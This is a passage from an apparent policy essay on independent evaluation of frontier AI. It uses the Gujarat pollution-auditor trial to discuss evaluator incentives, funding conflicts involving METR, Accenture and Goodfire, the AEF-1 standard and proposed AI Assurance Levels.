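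AI evaluation differs from this model because most of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits that don't try to earn as much as they can, and they publish far more than a certificate. Competition could also make things worse if developers can choose the most lenient evaluator, so *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for standard terms that prevent this.

But the model explains why the label "independently evaluated" can be valuable to a developer even when it is nearly useless to a reader. If an evaluator's involvement is enough to satisfy customers and politicians, neither the developer nor the evaluator has much reason to publish the findings. A reader can ask which results would have prevented the developer from using the label. If none would have, the label is no evidence of how safe the AI system is.

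### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from a randomised trial of factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required certain polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid, to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

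The trial covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got a new one that differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Other technical staff revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements.
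- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Many of their readings were just below the limit. If the auditors never failed a plant that was within the limit, then 52 of every 93 plants that passed were over it. For a regulator who already knew that 59% of all plants were over the limit, a pass lowered the probability for that plant only to 56%.

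Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from better equipment or more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. They presumably did so because they expected the regulator to see accurate readings.

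The most useful lesson for AI is that the same auditor can give different answers under different terms, so an evaluator's contract matters even when its reputation is good. The trial also shows that more honest reporting can change what companies do, which matters more than the quality of the reports.

The trial doesn't show that payment was the main cause, because the researchers introduced the central pool, random assignment and repeat measurements together. It gives little reason to think that a pool would work without the other two. A developer that paid into a common fund but still chose its evaluator would keep much of its power.

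Repeat measurements would also be harder in AI. A second visitor to a factory can put a probe in the same chimney, but nobody can measure whether a judgment such as "the risk is very low" was correct. A second team could still repeat the parts of an evaluation that produce numbers, by rerunning a randomly chosen tenth of the tests or rereading a tenth of the transcripts without knowing what the first team had found. This would have been a useful check on the Hugging Face investigators, who relied on AI agents to read most of their transcripts.

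Random assignment needs several evaluators who can do the same job. Few can test a model's knowledge of virology, and perhaps fewer have the security needed to work inside a developer. A fund could still choose at random from a short list of qualified evaluators, or have a committee choose without the developer's involvement.

The Gujarat trial might overstate the problem in AI evaluation. Its auditors sent their readings to a regulator and faced little risk of public embarrassment, whereas METR and Apollo Research publish under their own names, and other researchers look for their mistakes. The trial might also understate the problem, because a Gujarati auditor who lost one factory could find another, while an evaluator that loses access to OpenAI or Anthropic loses much of what it could evaluate.

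### Who pays AI evaluators

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts model access and free tokens. It also says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. AFP reports that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties could influence METR's findings even without payment, so a reader can reasonably give more weight to its findings about Anthropic when they are unfavourable.

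Refusing payment also keeps an evaluator small. In late 2025, METR told its supporters that its three main workstreams could each make good use of about $5 million in the following year, or about $15 million in all. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which comes to at least $400 million a year between them. The two sums pay for different things, but the second is more than 25 times the first, which suggests that Anthropic and Accenture will be able to hire more people.

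Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". It would like the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Until then, it plans to try different arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Accenture is free to do similar work for other developers.

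Accenture's business interest in Claude may be a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic set up a joint business group to sell Claude to large firms. Anthropic said at the time that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales, even if its evaluators got the same fee whatever they found.

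The evaluators' open letter of September 2026 also sets three conditions on commercial ties, according to AFP. An embedded evaluator should not be owned or governed by a leading AI company, should not have "other significant commercial business" with one, and should not accept payment or reward that depends on its findings. Accenture seems to break the second condition through the joint business group, but there is no sign that it breaks the other two.

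Marc Warner runs Faculty, the part of Accenture that leads the evaluation. He told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Accenture could make its reports easier to trust by separating Faculty's pay and promotions from its Claude business and publishing the rules for that separation. It also has a reputation to protect with customers who don't use Claude. These are reasons to read its reports with an open mind, though they don't remove the conflict of interest.

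METR appears to meet all three conditions, but the condition on rewards is hard to apply even to an unpaid evaluator, because continued access is a kind of reward.

Ties between an evaluator and a developer can also appear later. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Thezvi mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. The refusal could be a sign of independence, but an evaluator that a developer might want to buy still has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Readers should ask about possible future deals as well as current ones.

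Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. It argues that donations have filled the funding gap so far but are too small and unpredictable to support the whole field. With a common fund, no single developer could punish an evaluator by stopping its fee. But the Forum is the developers' own industry body, so someone else would still need to choose the evaluators. Otherwise, an evaluator that criticised the whole industry could get no work.

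Anthropic uses both paid and unpaid evaluators. If Accenture and METR separately answered the same question with the same access, readers could see whether the paid evaluator judged Anthropic more favorably. A single comparison would be weak evidence, since the two also differ in skill and experience, but it would be better than guessing the effect of payment from the contracts.

### What AEF-1 lets a reader trust

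A standard can save readers some of the work of investigating each evaluator's contract and finances. The voluntary standard AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives the standard's full title as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* and dates version 1 to December 2025. METR, whose staff helped to write it, describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency.

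AEF-1 is a standard for evaluators' operating conditions. If an evaluator has met it, a reader can have some confidence that the evaluator had a reasonable chance to do honest work. The reader still can't tell whether the tests were good or whether the conclusion follows from them, since even an evaluator with plenty of time and no conflicts of interest can, for example, choose a poor benchmark.

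A standard is also useful when an evaluator falls short of it. AEF-1 gives 20 business days as the usual minimum, so readers can see that SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra were a fifth of that, and can treat any failure to find a problem as weak evidence.

Outsiders will struggle to check whether an evaluation met the AEF-1 standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applies AEF-1 to a set of evaluation projects using public documents. Because the contracts were secret, the paper judges access and independence from whatever signs were visible. It warns that "not documented" means only that nobody reported something, and that AEF-1, which was designed for outside evaluations of developers' systems, fits some of the cases imperfectly. An evaluator that claims to follow AEF-1 can help by publishing its answer on each point, including the terms it failed to get.

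### What the AI Assurance Levels add

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. They are easy to confuse with Charnock and colleagues' access levels (AL1 to AL3), which describe what an evaluator can do with a model. An AAL also covers the company behind the model and how much the auditors had to rely on the company's unverified claims.

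| Standard | What a reader could trust | What the reader would still have to assume | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | The evaluator worked under minimum conditions | The tests were good and the conclusion follows | Voluntary |
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | Much of the company's information was accurate | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | Conclusions about risks across the company, with more non-public evidence | The company didn't set out to deceive the auditors | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
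| AAL-3 | Conclusions that depend on fewer assumptions | Any deception was too small or too unlikely to matter | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The company didn't deceive the auditors about anything significant | The auditors were competent and honest | Not yet feasible |

By this scale, METR's Frontier Risk Report has some features of AAL-2, since it covered the models that four companies used internally and drew on private disclosures. But METR had to rely on the companies' own unverified statements about some of their training, and a reader should give less weight to the conclusions that depend on those statements. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research also covers much more than a single public model. But OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can talk to and can withhold files, so even an excellent report from Apollo couldn't rule out deception.

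Higher levels require auditors to look at more of the company. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that each step from a single model to a system, and then to many agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result. "It's a mess", she said. An AAL-2 audit could therefore be more relevant than a narrow test but less precise. The narrow test may be better for a reader who wants to know whether a model can complete one kind of cyberattack.

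An assurance level is only credible if evaluators can't award it to themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. It also calls for evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and for staff to observe a waiting period before moving between developers and auditors. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, so they would benefit if developers needed more audits. This interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the proposed rules would also apply to the authors' own organisations.

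Nobody yet has the authority to award an AAL. If a report mentions one, the reader should look for the reasons behind it: which company statements the auditors checked, which they accepted without checking, and which files they requested but didn't get. These details are useful even if the report gives no AAL.
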